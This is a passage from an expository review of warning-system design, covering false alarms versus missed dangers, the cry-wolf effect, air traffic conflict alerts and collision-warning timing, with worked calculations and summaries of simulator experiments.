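Nadler and colleagues also point out that drivers may change their behaviour when the threshold changes. In another invented example, a stricter setting reduces the number of threats that the driver responds to from 16.7 to 15.5 out of 20 if her attention stays the same. If she watches the road more because the system now misses more threats, the number can rise to about 18. To account for changes in compliance, Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, altered the standard cost calculation for weather warnings so that fewer people obey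 when more warnings are false. The simple formula assumes that everybody obeys every time, so it gives designers only a starting point.

### Adding the driver's own look at the road

Drivers usually have other evidence besides the alarm. Suppose the alarm has raised the odds of danger to 99:1,000, and the driver then looks up and sees brake lights close ahead. If that sight is 20 times as likely when there is danger as when there is not, it multiplies the odds by 20. They become 1,980:1,000, which is a probability of about 66%.

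If she sees nothing alarming, whether she should still brake depends on how often a glance misses a real danger. Suppose she would see warning signs in 80% of real dangers and 4% of false alarms, again a ratio of 20. Seeing nothing then lowers the probability of danger from 9% to 2%. This is still above the 1% threshold for braking, so she should brake whatever she sees, and the glance only delays her. If she would see signs in 95% of real dangers and 4.75% of false alarms, the same ratio, seeing nothing would lower the probability to 0.5%, and she could reasonably drive on. Looking first is worthwhile only if the result could change her decision and she would still have time to act on it.

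Multiplying the ratios assumes that the alarm and the glance are independent, given whether there is real danger. In safe situations, the glance must be as likely to mislead the driver when the alarm sounds as when it doesn't, and in dangerous ones it must be as likely to reveal the danger. This assumption often fails. A van drifting towards the lane line may set off the radar and also look to the driver as if it is about to cut in. If such cases meant that her glance showed warning signs in 20% of false alarms rather than 4%, an alarm followed by such a glance would mean danger only 28% of the time, instead of 66%.

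Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its impact. For example, a red symbol on the dashboard adds no information to the tone if both come from the same radar. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had the same weakness.

### What silence justifies

In his 2004 paper, Meyer worked out how people should respond to both states of a warning system, using a simplified cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an aircraft's engine. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, summarise the result by saying that compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance on silence only on the negative predictive value. How often silence is wrong should therefore not affect what a pilot does on hearing the ice warning. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, however,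 a lower positive predictive value also reduced people's reliance on silence.

Both values change when the system or its surroundings change. A lower threshold makes silence more trustworthy and usually makes alarms less so, and a lower base rate has the same effect. Meyer's result is about how to respond to given values, so it doesn't mean that a designer can change one without affecting the other.

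Even with a very high negative predictive value, a driver may still need to watch the road when the system is silent. In the example, she shouldn't brake during silence, because the chance of danger is about one in a million and braking is worthwhile only above 1%. But watching the road is much less of a burden than braking. By the same arithmetic, she can stop watching only if a missed danger is less than about a million times as bad as a moment of watching, and a fatal crash could easily be worse than that.

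The figure of one in a million also assumes the system is working. If there is a 1% chance that snow is covering the sensor, the probability of danger during silence roughly doubles, because a blocked sensor is always silent and its silence leaves the risk at the original 1 in 10,000.

### Where the standard is hard to apply

Almost nobody knows the base rate for a particular driver on a particular road. Du and colleagues did not give it to the participants in their experiment, who had to estimate it. With the same system and costs as before, a tenfold error in either direction changes the answer considerably:

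| Danger occurs in | Alarms that are real | Best threshold | Brake for every alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 encounters | 50% | 10 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 100 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.98% | 1,000 | No, by a hair |

Counting real and false alarms directly gives the positive predictive value without a base rate. To get the hit rate, somebody also has to find the dangers for which no alarm sounded. Swets and colleagues note that wrongly classified cases make a system look less accurate than it is, and with rare dangers the effect can be very large. Suppose reviewers of the million encounters wrongly labelled 1 in 10,000 safe ones as dangerous, regardless of whether the alarm sounded. They would count 200 dangers instead of 100, and the hit rate would appear to be about 50% instead of 99%.

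The harm done by a false alarm is also disputed. A needless stop may only irritate a car driver but can injure standing passengers on a bus, and Nadler and colleagues say that further experiments are needed to find the values for a real calculation. The harm also depends on the response. Lifting a foot off the accelerator does very little harm, so a much weaker alarm can justify it than would justify hard braking. Swets and colleagues therefore suggest that a system may need two or three thresholds, for a graded set of actions.

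People also disagree about what counts as a danger. In *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) use the example of air traffic control. Their basic rule defines a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller with many aircraft climbing and descending may want to act when two are 8 miles apart, yet not worry much about two in level flight 6 miles apart. They therefore give each situation a degree of danger between 0 and 1, so that an alarm can be partly a hit and partly a false alarm. This is more realistic, but somebody still has to decide how much danger a distance of 6 miles represents.

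The main dispute about collision warnings is whether to count unnecessary alarms as hits. Nadler and colleagues do, because drivers understand them and these alarms build trust. On that view, about 55% of the warnings in the road test that Lees and Lee cite were hits. The drivers received nearly 500 warnings, so the figure would probably be close to zero if only warnings that prevented a crash counted.

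Either definition can lead to a sensible decision if the designer's estimate of the harm from a miss matches it. Most hard braking by the car ahead would not end in a crash even without a warning, so a designer who counts every instance as a danger has to use a much lower average harm for a miss. Combining the 55% with the harm from a crash would make the alarm seem far more worth obeying than it is.

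## Choosing between false alarms and missed dangers

People adjust to whatever warning threshold a designer chooses. False alarms can make them respond late or not at all, while missed dangers can force them to keep watch when the system should have freed them for other tasks. A designer needs to know how large these effects are before choosing between the two errors, but experimental results conflict.

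### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

After false alarms, people respond less readily to later alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz used the name for his 1983 book on false alarms. In the mild form, people still respond but check first, which delays their response. Getty and colleagues, for example, found that people responded more slowly to warnings with a lower positive predictive value. In the severe form, people ignore some or all of the alarms.

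Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

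Matching is a poor policy if nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. Out of 100 alarms, the number of correct decisions would be:

| True alarms | Respond to all | Respond to none | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 75 | 25 | 62.5 |

Matching never beats the better of the two simple policies, and the earlier braking example showed that it can do much worse when misses do more harm than needless responses. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe matching as an instinctive tendency that people may be able to overrule.

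However, responding to 25% of alarms isn't always a mistake. If 25% of the alarms are true, someone who checked each one and responded only to the true ones would have the same response rate. The response rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people use an alarm unless the researchers also report which alarms people answered.

Unreliable alarms can also make people respond too often. Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, tested 40 distracted drivers in a simulator with four kinds of warning. Three-quarters of the alarms were true in one drive and a quarter in the other. Drivers responded to true forward collision warnings about equally fast in both. But across all four warnings, they took needless evasive action after 1.7% of false alarms when most alarms were true and 39.3% when most were false, which is the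 opposite of the cry-wolf effect.

In the unreliable drive, drivers did respond more slowly to warnings about a vehicle approaching fast from behind, and their accuracy fell from 86% to 58%. They may have found these alarms harder to check because the danger was behind them, but a fifth of the data for this warning were inconclusive.

### A lower threshold in a simulated cockpit

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested what happens when a designer lowers the alert threshold and leaves the rest of the system almost unchanged. Twelve student pilots had a neutral alert, and another twelve had one that was prone to false alarms. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, to simulate flying, while watching a small traffic display where a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. The alert was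 supposed to go off if an aircraft was going to come within three miles, and the pilot then had to click on that aircraft.

Both alerts were right about 75% of the time. For the one prone to false alarms, the article's table gives different counts from those of Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, the dissertation behind the article:

| | Neutral | False-alarm-prone (article) | False-alarm-prone (dissertation) |
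|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 42 | 36 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Correct silences | 24 | 18 | 24 |
| Positive predictive value | 78% | 72% | 69% |
| Negative predictive value | 71% | 82% | 86% |

The dissertation's counts are probably right, because the article's text gives 4 misses in 40 conflicts and a positive predictive value of 0.70. With either set of counts, the lower threshold made an alarm a little less trustworthy and the absence of an alarm rather more trustworthy.

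The cry-wolf effect was small. Average response times with the two alerts differed by about 0.6 seconds, which could easily be due to chance. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone alert were about a second slower when the tracking task was easy, and also when the alert had an extra, intermediate level. But they were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and their tracking error was about 11% smaller. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are right to prefer false alarms to misses, but advise caution about systems with much lower thresholds, where far fewer than half of the alarms may be true.

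The improvement in accuracy is suspiciously large. When someone combines two independent sources of evidence perfectly, the square of the joint d′ is the sum of the squares of the separate ones. The false-alarm-prone alert had a d′ of 1.54, so to reach 3.38 the pilots needed a d′ of about 3.0 from the traffic display alone. The other group reached only 1.89 with the same display and an alert. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave the pilots more time to see how each conflict developed, but they admit that the improvement "remains somewhat unexplained". The two groups may also have differed in skill, although their flying experience was similar.

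They argue that tracking improved because fewer misses let pilots spend less time watching the traffic. But Colcombe recorded the pilots' eye movements and found no change in where they looked. Her abstract reports worse tracking with more false alarms, although the averages in her results match the article's. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a moderate increase in false alarms need not do much harm than that it helps.

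### Alarms that drivers can explain

Wickens and Colcombe counted every alarm without a conflict as false. Lees and Lee propose a finer classification, which uses the three grounds of trust from Lee and Moray. Purpose is whether the designer intended the alarm to sound in such a situation, process is whether the driver can understand why it sounded, and performance is whether it was useful. This gives eight types:

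| Type of alarm | Intended | Understandable | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unnecessary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incomprehensible | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unappreciated | Yes | No | No |
| Fortuitous | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inadvertent or nuisance | No | Yes | No |
| Unforeseen | No | No | Yes |
| False | No | No | No |

For example, an alarm set off by a car in the next lane is a nuisance alarm if the driver can work out what caused it.

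Their simulator experiment divided 64 drivers into four groups of 16, and half of each group also had to search through a list on a touchscreen. One group had no warning system, and another received five alarms, all accurate. The other two groups received the same five alarms plus twelve more, which were unnecessary for one group and false for the other, so only 29% of their alarms signalled a real threat.

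Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and slowed by an average of 3.35 metres per second. They braked for only 35% of the false alarms and slowed by 0.23 metres per second. This comparison overstates the effect of the unnecessary alarms, because each came with something visible to brake for, such as a car straightening up in a parking space. Drivers sometimes braked for these events without an alarm, though less often.

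The drivers' responses to later, genuine threats are more informative, since every group with a system then received the same accurate warning. Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Those who had received false alarms slowed less and swerved more, much like drivers with no system. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.8 with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with only accurate ones and 2.5 with false ones. The difference between 3.8 and 3.3 is too small to suggest that unnecessary alarms are better for trust than accurate alarms alone.

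Undistracted drivers with the perfectly accurate system were slower to lift off the accelerator than those who got unnecessary alarms or had no system. Lees and Lee suspect that these drivers had learned to wait for the warning. If so, even a perfectly accurate system can have a drawback, because it encourages people to assume they are safe when it is silent.

The experiment has some important limits:

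- In the final event, a parked car pulled out suddenly, and no measure differed significantly between the groups.
- Each false alarm sounded 100 metres before or after a traffic event, so drivers may have learned something from it.
- Drivers may grow tired of unnecessary alarms after months of use, which a 27-minute drive could not show.

The comparison also can't show whether purpose or process matters to trust, because unnecessary and false alarms differ in both, as the table shows. The experiment did not include nuisance alarms, which would separate the two because they are understandable but unintended.

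Lees and Lee advise designers to put more effort into eliminating false alarms than unnecessary ones, which seems sensible. Raising the alarm threshold can remove false alarms, but it can also remove unnecessary alarms and some accurate ones. A more targeted change, such as better sensing on curves, could remove alarms caused by roadside objects without making the system miss more real dangers.

### Which error does more harm?

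Wickens and Colcombe found misses harmful, but an experiment from the same university suggests that false alarms do more harm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while watching a gauge. The students had to press a key when the reading left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. This happened in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid and some had a perfect one. The others had an aid that was right on 60% of trials. Its 32 errors were either all false alarms or all misses, and the students knew which to expect.

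| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Students' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

Students were slower and less accurate with the false-alarm-prone aid than with no aid. They eventually agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but apparently only after checking the gauge, and they accepted 35% of its false ones. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms as fast as students with a perfect aid did.

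False alarms also affected what students did while the alarm was silent. Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But their tracking on silent trials was significantly worse than that of students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues produced similar evidence. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded eye movements in a drone-flying simulation and found that frequent false alarms drew attention towards the gauges (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*).

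Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms are worse than misses, because false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance on silence, while misses reduce only reliance on silence. They suggest three possible reasons. False alarms may interrupt people more. They are also obvious, whereas a miss may go unnoticed, so they may lead people to think the whole system is error-prone. Finally, people may look at the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alarm quickly, but this doesn't fit well with the slow responses.

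The conclusion is too broad, for three reasons. First, a missed failure stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds unless the student responded, whereas a driver may have only two or three seconds to notice that the car ahead has braked. Abe and colleagues' drivers, who had much less time than the students, braked late when the alarm failed. Second, the students' d′ gives no extra weight to a missed failure, although in a car it could mean a crash. Third, the two unreliable aids did not differ significantly in their effect on tracking.

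The results also conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared different mixtures of errors. Wickens and Colcombe compared equal numbers of misses and false alarms with a lower threshold at which a fifth of the errors were misses, and about 70% of the alarms at that lower threshold were still true. Dixon and colleagues compared two extremes, and only 56% of the alarms from their false-alarm-prone aid were true. Adding a few false alarms may do little harm, while adding a great many may do a lot.

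It is more useful to ask how many dangers people deal with in time. Let H be the system's hit rate, c the proportion of true alarms to which people respond in time, and s the proportion of unsignalled dangers that they catch themselves. Then

dangers dealt with = H × c + (1 − H) × s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision warning catches 90% of dangers, and that drivers respond in time to 95% of its true alarms and catch 60% of the dangers it misses. Drivers and the warning together then deal with 91.5% of all dangers. If a lower threshold raises the hit rate to 98% and drivers behave as before, the total rises to 94.3%. But if the extra false alarms reduce timely responses from 95% to 90%, the total falls to 89.4%. The lower threshold helps only if drivers still respond in time to more than about 92% of true alarms, so a drop of about three percentage points in timely responses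 cancels the eight-point gain in the hit rate. This calculation leaves out the drawbacks of braking for false alarms.

### Is a poor aid worse than none?

In a 2007 review of experiments, Wickens and Dixon concluded that an aid is worse than none if it is less than about 70% reliable. Wickens and Colcombe put the limit at about 75%, and add that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid when they would do better to ignore it. The false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment fits this claim. With the miss-prone aid, which was also 60% reliable, accuracy and speed did not differ significantly from those with no aid.

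A perfectly rational user could ignore a poor aid, so it would do no harm unless it distracted her. The claim is therefore partly about human weakness, since people find some bad advice hard to ignore. In Meyer's experiment with a warning indicator, students had particular trouble ignoring worthless warnings when the display combined them with the information they were judging.

A single percentage is also a poor measure of an aid. If a danger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, a broken alarm that never sounds is 99.99% reliable. The percentage also depends on the alarm's threshold. Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid was 60% reliable, and Wickens and Colcombe's neutral alert was 75% reliable. Yet the first aid was no worse at telling danger from safety, as measured by d′. Its d′ was about 1.4 (counting half a miss, because it had none), compared with 1.33 for the neutral alert.

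The limit should also depend on how well people do without help. A 70% reliable aid is more useful to someone who is right 55% of the time than to someone who is right 95% of the time. In Lees and Lee's experiment, distracted drivers responded to threats sooner with the false-alarm-prone system than with no system, although only 29% of its alarms were true. That 29% is a positive predictive value, so it can't be compared directly with the 70% limit, but the result shows that a system can help distracted drivers even when most of its alarms are false.

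People also waste much of the benefit of good aids. In 2017, Bartlett and McCarley gave people a 93% reliable aid for judging whether a pattern of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. They compared the results with seven models of how people might combine the aid's output with their own judgement, and the two least efficient models fitted best. A designer therefore can't treat 70% reliability as the cutoff for whether a sensor will help, and can only find out by testing people with and without it.

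### False alerts in air traffic control

Most of this evidence comes from students and simulators, which present far more dangers per hour than people meet at work. Air traffic control offers a better test because controllers work for years with alerts that are often wrong. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisances at centres handling aircraft en route, and 44% at those handling traffic near airports. The estimate for en route low-altitude warnings was 91%.

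*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of those alerts were very brief. A controller who ignores an alert that disappears by itself may have judged the situation correctly. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to look at how controllers respond to true alerts. Friedman-Berg and colleagues' estimates can't show whether the effect exists either, because the team used controllers' responses to help decide which alerts were nuisances.

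In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond to it late, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. In many cases, controllers had acted before the alert went off.

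This is good evidence that false alarms don't inevitably make professionals ignore true ones, but five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect. Unlike drivers, controllers watch the traffic continuously on a radar display, so they can often see why an alert has sounded and whether it matters. Many of their false alerts may therefore be closer to Lees and Lee's unnecessary alarms. And slightly more than half of the alerts were true, compared with 9% in the earlier collision example.

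Some alert systems are much worse. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms (2024)* reports that 313 of 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months in West African airspace were false, and warns that controllers might start to disregard alerts as a result. That seems plausible, but a count of false alerts doesn't show how controllers respond to true ones. At two true alerts in 11 months, it would take decades to observe enough responses to find out.

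### Choosing a threshold and spotting a bad one

A designer could combine the calculation from costs and base rates with these findings as follows:

1. Decide what counts as a danger and what the user should do about it. Estimate the harm from a miss and from a needless response using the same definition of danger.
2. Calculate the best threshold as if people obeyed every alarm, and choose a stricter and a more lenient setting on either side of it.
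3. Work out both predictive values and the number of alarms per hour or per 100 miles for each setting. Use the base rate expected on the road, since simulators usually contain far too many dangers.
4. Sort the alarms that signal no danger into Lees and Lee's types. Try to remove the ones that users can't explain by improving the sensor or software before raising the threshold.
5. Test all three settings, and no system at all, on people who have other things to do. Measure how often they respond to true alarms in time, how often they catch unsignalled dangers and how often they respond needlessly.
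6. Put these results into the formula for dangers dealt with, add the harm from needless responses, and choose the setting with the least total harm.

People testing a warning system should not know which setting they have. The FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes such a test for the conflict alerts used near airports, which cover conflicts predicted within the next 40 seconds. A 2018 field study had suggested that shortening this to 30 or 35 seconds might reduce nuisance alerts without compromising safety. Before deciding, the agency ran an eight-week simulation in which controllers did not know how many seconds ahead the alerts covered.

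The threshold is probably too low if people respond to true alarms more slowly than they did at first, or if they often brake or swerve when there is no danger. Another sign is that they switch the alarm off or routinely override it, as hospital staff do with many alerts. A low response rate on its own is weaker evidence, because people may be ignoring only the alarms that don't matter. The threshold is probably too high if people keep discovering dangers that never set off an alarm. Crash and near-miss records are the best place to look for these missed dangers, since users may not notice one that ends harmlessly.

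Constant checking during silence is harder to interpret. It can mean that the system misses too much, but the students with the false-alarm-prone aid also seem to have kept checking, even though their aid never missed a failure. Lowering the threshold for them would only have added false alarms. Before changing the threshold, the designer should find out which errors the users have experienced.

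## Calculating when a collision warning should sound

Choosing a threshold for a collision warning largely means choosing how early the alarm sounds, and a low threshold means an early alarm. Designers mostly use a rule based on either time to collision or stopping distance.

### Time to collision

Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car that is 60 metres from a parked lorry and approaching it at 20 metres per second has three seconds left.

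Jones and Hansman (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, work out how much time a driver needs to stop for a stationary object on a highway. They assume a speed of 60 mph and hard braking at 0.8 g, or eight-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. She then needs about 46 metres to stop. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react, she covers another 40 metres first, so the alarm has to sound about 86 metres from the object, when the time to collision is 3.2 seconds. For any stationary object,

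time needed = reaction time + speed / (2 × braking)

The 2 is there because a car that brakes steadily to a stop averages half its starting speed. A driver who takes three seconds to react needs 4.7 seconds, and one who takes six seconds needs 7.7. (Jones and Hansman's table has 7.2 for the slowest driver, which doesn't fit their own equations.)

No single time limit suits every speed and manoeuvre. With a 1.5-second reaction, a driver braking from 60 mph needs 3.2 seconds, but one at 30 mph needs only 2.4 seconds and one at 80 mph needs 3.8. In the same example, steering around the object takes 2.6 seconds including the reaction, so a driver who intends to steer hears the 3.2-second alarm before she needs to act.

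A more serious weakness is that the simple calculation assumes both vehicles will keep their present speeds. If two cars are travelling five metres apart at 80 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so the calculated time to collision is infinite. The alarm stays silent until the car in front brakes, which is too late for the warning to help.

### Stopping distance

The stopping-distance rule asks where each car would come to rest if the one in front braked hard now. The alarm sounds when the gap is no longer than

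warning distance = V₁ × RT + V₁² / (2 × D₁) − V₂² / (2 × D₂)

V₁ is the driver's speed, RT is her assumed reaction time and D₁ is her assumed deceleration. V₂ and D₂ are the speed and assumed deceleration of the car ahead. The first term is the distance she travels before she brakes, the second is her braking distance, and the third is the braking distance of the car ahead.

Abe and colleagues used this rule in their simulator, with a reaction time of 1.0 second and braking of 5.88 m/s² (0.6 g) for both cars. At 80 km/h, or 22.22 m/s, each car needs 41.99 metres to stop. If both are doing 80 km/h, the two braking distances cancel out and the warning distance is just the reaction distance, 22.2 metres. If the car ahead has already slowed to 18 m/s, it needs only 27.55 metres to stop, and the warning distance becomes

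22.22 + 41.99 − 27.55 = 36.7 metres

The warning distance is 64.2 metres when the car ahead is stationary. Assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds instead of 1.0 adds 11.1 metres in all three cases.

When two cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the driver behind has to start braking within her time headway to avoid a collision. Suppose both cars are doing 80 km/h and are 30 metres apart, which is a headway of 1.35 seconds. If the front car brakes at 5.88 m/s², the stopping-distance alarm sounds after 0.35 seconds and leaves the driver one second to start braking, which is exactly the reaction time used to calculate the alarm. An alarm set to a time to collision of 3.2 seconds sounds after 1.32 seconds and leaves her 0.03 seconds.

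The formula can also fail, because it compares only the places where the cars would stop. Suppose the designer assumes that the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.75 g, while the car ahead brakes at 0.40 g. If both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, the warning distance is only 4 metres. But the gap would shrink by 4.4 metres before the driver touched the brake, so the cars would collide long before either stopped. An algorithm that Burgett and colleagues published in 1998 avoids this by using different equations depending on which car stops first.

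### Why cautious assumptions bring unnecessary alarms

A designer who wants to protect slow or gentle drivers can assume a longer reaction time or weaker braking. At 80 km/h, with the car ahead able to brake at 5.88 m/s², the warning distances are:

| Assumed reaction | Assumed own braking | Car ahead also at 80 km/h | Car ahead at 18 m/s | Car ahead stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 5.88 m/s² | 22.2 m | 36.7 m | 64.2 m |
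| 1.5 s | 5.88 m/s² | 33.3 m | 47.8 m | 75.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 42.0 m | 56.4 m | 84.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 53.1 m | 67.5 m | 95.1 m |

Together, these assumptions more than double the warning distance for two cars at the same speed, though each looks reasonable on its own. The longer distance is a headway of 2.4 seconds, so the alarm would sound for a driver who was following at a steady two seconds and was in no danger. Assuming that the car ahead brakes harder would lengthen the distance further. One remedy is to delay the warning until the car ahead begins to brake, but this leaves the driver less time to respond.

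Jones and Hansman give two reasons why earlier alarms are more often unnecessary. The situation has more time to resolve itself, for example because the car ahead turns off the road. Sensors are also less accurate at long range, so they report more hazards that don't exist. In *Adapting Collision Warnings to Real-Time Estimates of Driver Distraction*, Smith, Witt and colleagues describe an American road test in which 96 drivers later reviewed alarms from their own trips. The drivers judged 53% of alarms useful when the vehicle ahead had stayed in their lane, but only 33% when it had been moving into or out of the lane. Delaying the alarm would probably have prevented some of those set off by vehicles changing lanes, because the other vehicle would have moved out of the way.

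Jones and Hansman compare alarm timings by plotting the chance that an alarm leads to a successful escape against the chance that it is unnecessary. The curve depends on the driver as well as the sensor. If the driver can respond in one second instead of three, the alarm can sound later, when the danger is clearer, and still leave time to avoid a collision.

### Early and late warnings for distracted drivers

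The best-known test of warning times is in Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*. They used Burgett's algorithm, in which the designer chooses values for the driver's reaction time, how hard the driver brakes, and the smallest acceptable gap between the cars. They kept the reaction time at 1.5 seconds and the gap at 2 metres, and varied only the assumed braking. Assuming gentle braking of 0.40 g gave an early warning, and assuming hard braking of 0.75 g gave a late one.

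The early warning's timing is easy to check by hand in one of the study's conditions. The driver was travelling at 35 mph, 1.7 seconds behind a car that braked at 0.40 g. Assuming both cars braked equally hard, she had to start braking within 1.7 seconds to avoid a collision. Subtracting 1.5 seconds for her reaction and 0.13 seconds for the 2-metre margin leaves 0.07 seconds, so the early warning sounded 0.07 seconds after the car ahead began braking. The late warning sounded after 1.00 second.

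The first experiment put 120 drivers aged 25 to 55 in a moving-base simulator at the University of Iowa. The researchers told them the purpose was to judge how realistic the simulator was. From time to time, a recorded voice asked the driver to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared in a rapid series of numbers. Twice, pressing the button also made the car ahead brake to a stop, once at 35 mph on a rural road and once at 55 mph on a freeway. Other traffic made it hard to steer around the car. A third of the drivers got early warnings, a third got late ones and a third got none, so there were 80 braking events in each group.

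| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time of warning after the car ahead braked | 0.15 s | 1.34 s | – |
| Events that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Average impact speed (zero if no collision) | 0.88 m/s | 1.68 m/s | 4.74 m/s |
| Time until the driver released the accelerator | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| Time from first braking to hardest braking | 1.91 s | 1.74 s | 1.42 s |

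The early warning cut collisions by about 81% and the late one by about half. Lee and colleagues also report that the two warnings reduced the severity of collisions by 96.5% and 87.5%, and they repeat these figures in the journal version, *Collision Warning Timing, Driver Distraction, and Driver Response to Imminent Rear-End Collisions* (2002). The severity figures are almost certainly too high. Severity here means kinetic energy, which depends on the square of the speed, and the percentages match what you get by squaring the average impact speeds in the table, which include a zero for every collision avoided. The correct method is to square each impact speed before averaging. If all the collisions within a group happened at the same speed, the reductions would be roughly 82% and 75%. On the same assumption, the few collisions with an early warning happened at about 10 m/s, almost as fast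 as those without any warning, so the early warning mainly prevented crashes and did little to reduce the severity of the remaining ones.

Warnings worked by getting drivers to take their foot off the accelerator sooner. They did not make drivers move to the brake faster or brake harder on average, and drivers who had a warning took longer to reach their hardest braking. The extra time let them slow down more gradually, which might reduce the risk of being hit from behind. In a third experiment, with 40 more drivers, Lee and colleagues made the warning 10 decibels louder or quieter, but the change had no consistent effect. They conclude that a warning simply returns drivers' attention to the road, and that drivers then brake according to what they see.

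The late warning halved collisions, even though drivers released the accelerator only about a tenth of a second sooner than with no warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The average seems to hide the slowest responses. Lee and colleagues sorted the events into six groups by how drivers had responded. In the worst group, drivers took an average of three seconds to release the accelerator, and 85% of events ended in a collision. That group contained 24 events with no warning, 7 with a late warning and 3 with an early one. A late warning did little for drivers who were about to look up anyway, but it helped many who would otherwise have noticed the danger far too late.

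Poor timing explains most of the failures that followed a warning better than distrust does. Lee and colleagues suggest that some drivers ignored the warnings, possibly because they didn't trust them, since drivers had received a warning in 46 of the 88 events in the two least successful groups. However, 36 of those 46 warnings were late. Most of these events were in a group where drivers released the accelerator after 2.28 seconds on average, only about a second after a typical late warning, and drivers who respond that quickly are not ignoring it.

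The simulator also favoured early warnings more than real driving would. There were no false alarms in the experiment, and drivers heard only three warnings in half an hour. The earliest came 0.06 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, which would give a real sensor very little time to confirm the braking. Lee and colleagues later used a computer model of the driver to test other settings, and found that a 1.5-second reaction time with braking of about 0.4 g was promising. But the model favoured cautious settings because it counted only collisions and not unnecessary alarms.

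### Do attentive drivers need a warning?

In the second experiment, 20 drivers faced the same situations without the counting task, half with the early warning and half with no warning. Lee and colleagues compared them with 20 distracted drivers from the first experiment who had faced the milder version of the braking event.

| Events that ended in a collision | Early warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
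| Distracted drivers | 2.1% | 37.9% |
| Undistracted drivers | 0.7% | 14.2% |

Drivers with a warning released the accelerator after 1.03 seconds on average, compared with 1.73 without one, and the gain was similar whether or not they were distracted. Lee and colleagues conclude that attentive drivers benefit as much as distracted ones. The evidence on collisions is thin, though. Each of the four groups had only 20 events, so the 14.2% represents about three collisions. (The percentages are statistical estimates, which is why 0.7% of 20 events is possible.)

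Experiencing one event reduced collisions nearly as much as the warning did. Among drivers with no warning, distracted and undistracted together, 46% of first events ended in a collision, compared with 6% of second events. With a warning, the rates were 3.1% and zero. First events are the better guide to ordinary driving, because few drivers have had a near miss in the previous quarter of an hour, so figures that combine first and second events understate how much an early warning helps.

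Smith and colleagues report a contrary result from SAVE-IT, an American research programme on adaptive warnings. In its simulator, attentive drivers released the accelerator at about the same time with or without a warning, although 10 to 15% of events ended in a collision. They suggest that the Iowa projectors may have made it unusually hard to see the car ahead slowing, which would have made a warning more useful. The Iowa experiment also used earlier warnings and lower speeds. Both results may be correct for the conditions tested. A warning can help an attentive driver when the danger is hard to see, such as a car braking gently in fog or far ahead, but helps little when brake lights come on right in front of her.

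### Timing that adapts to the driver

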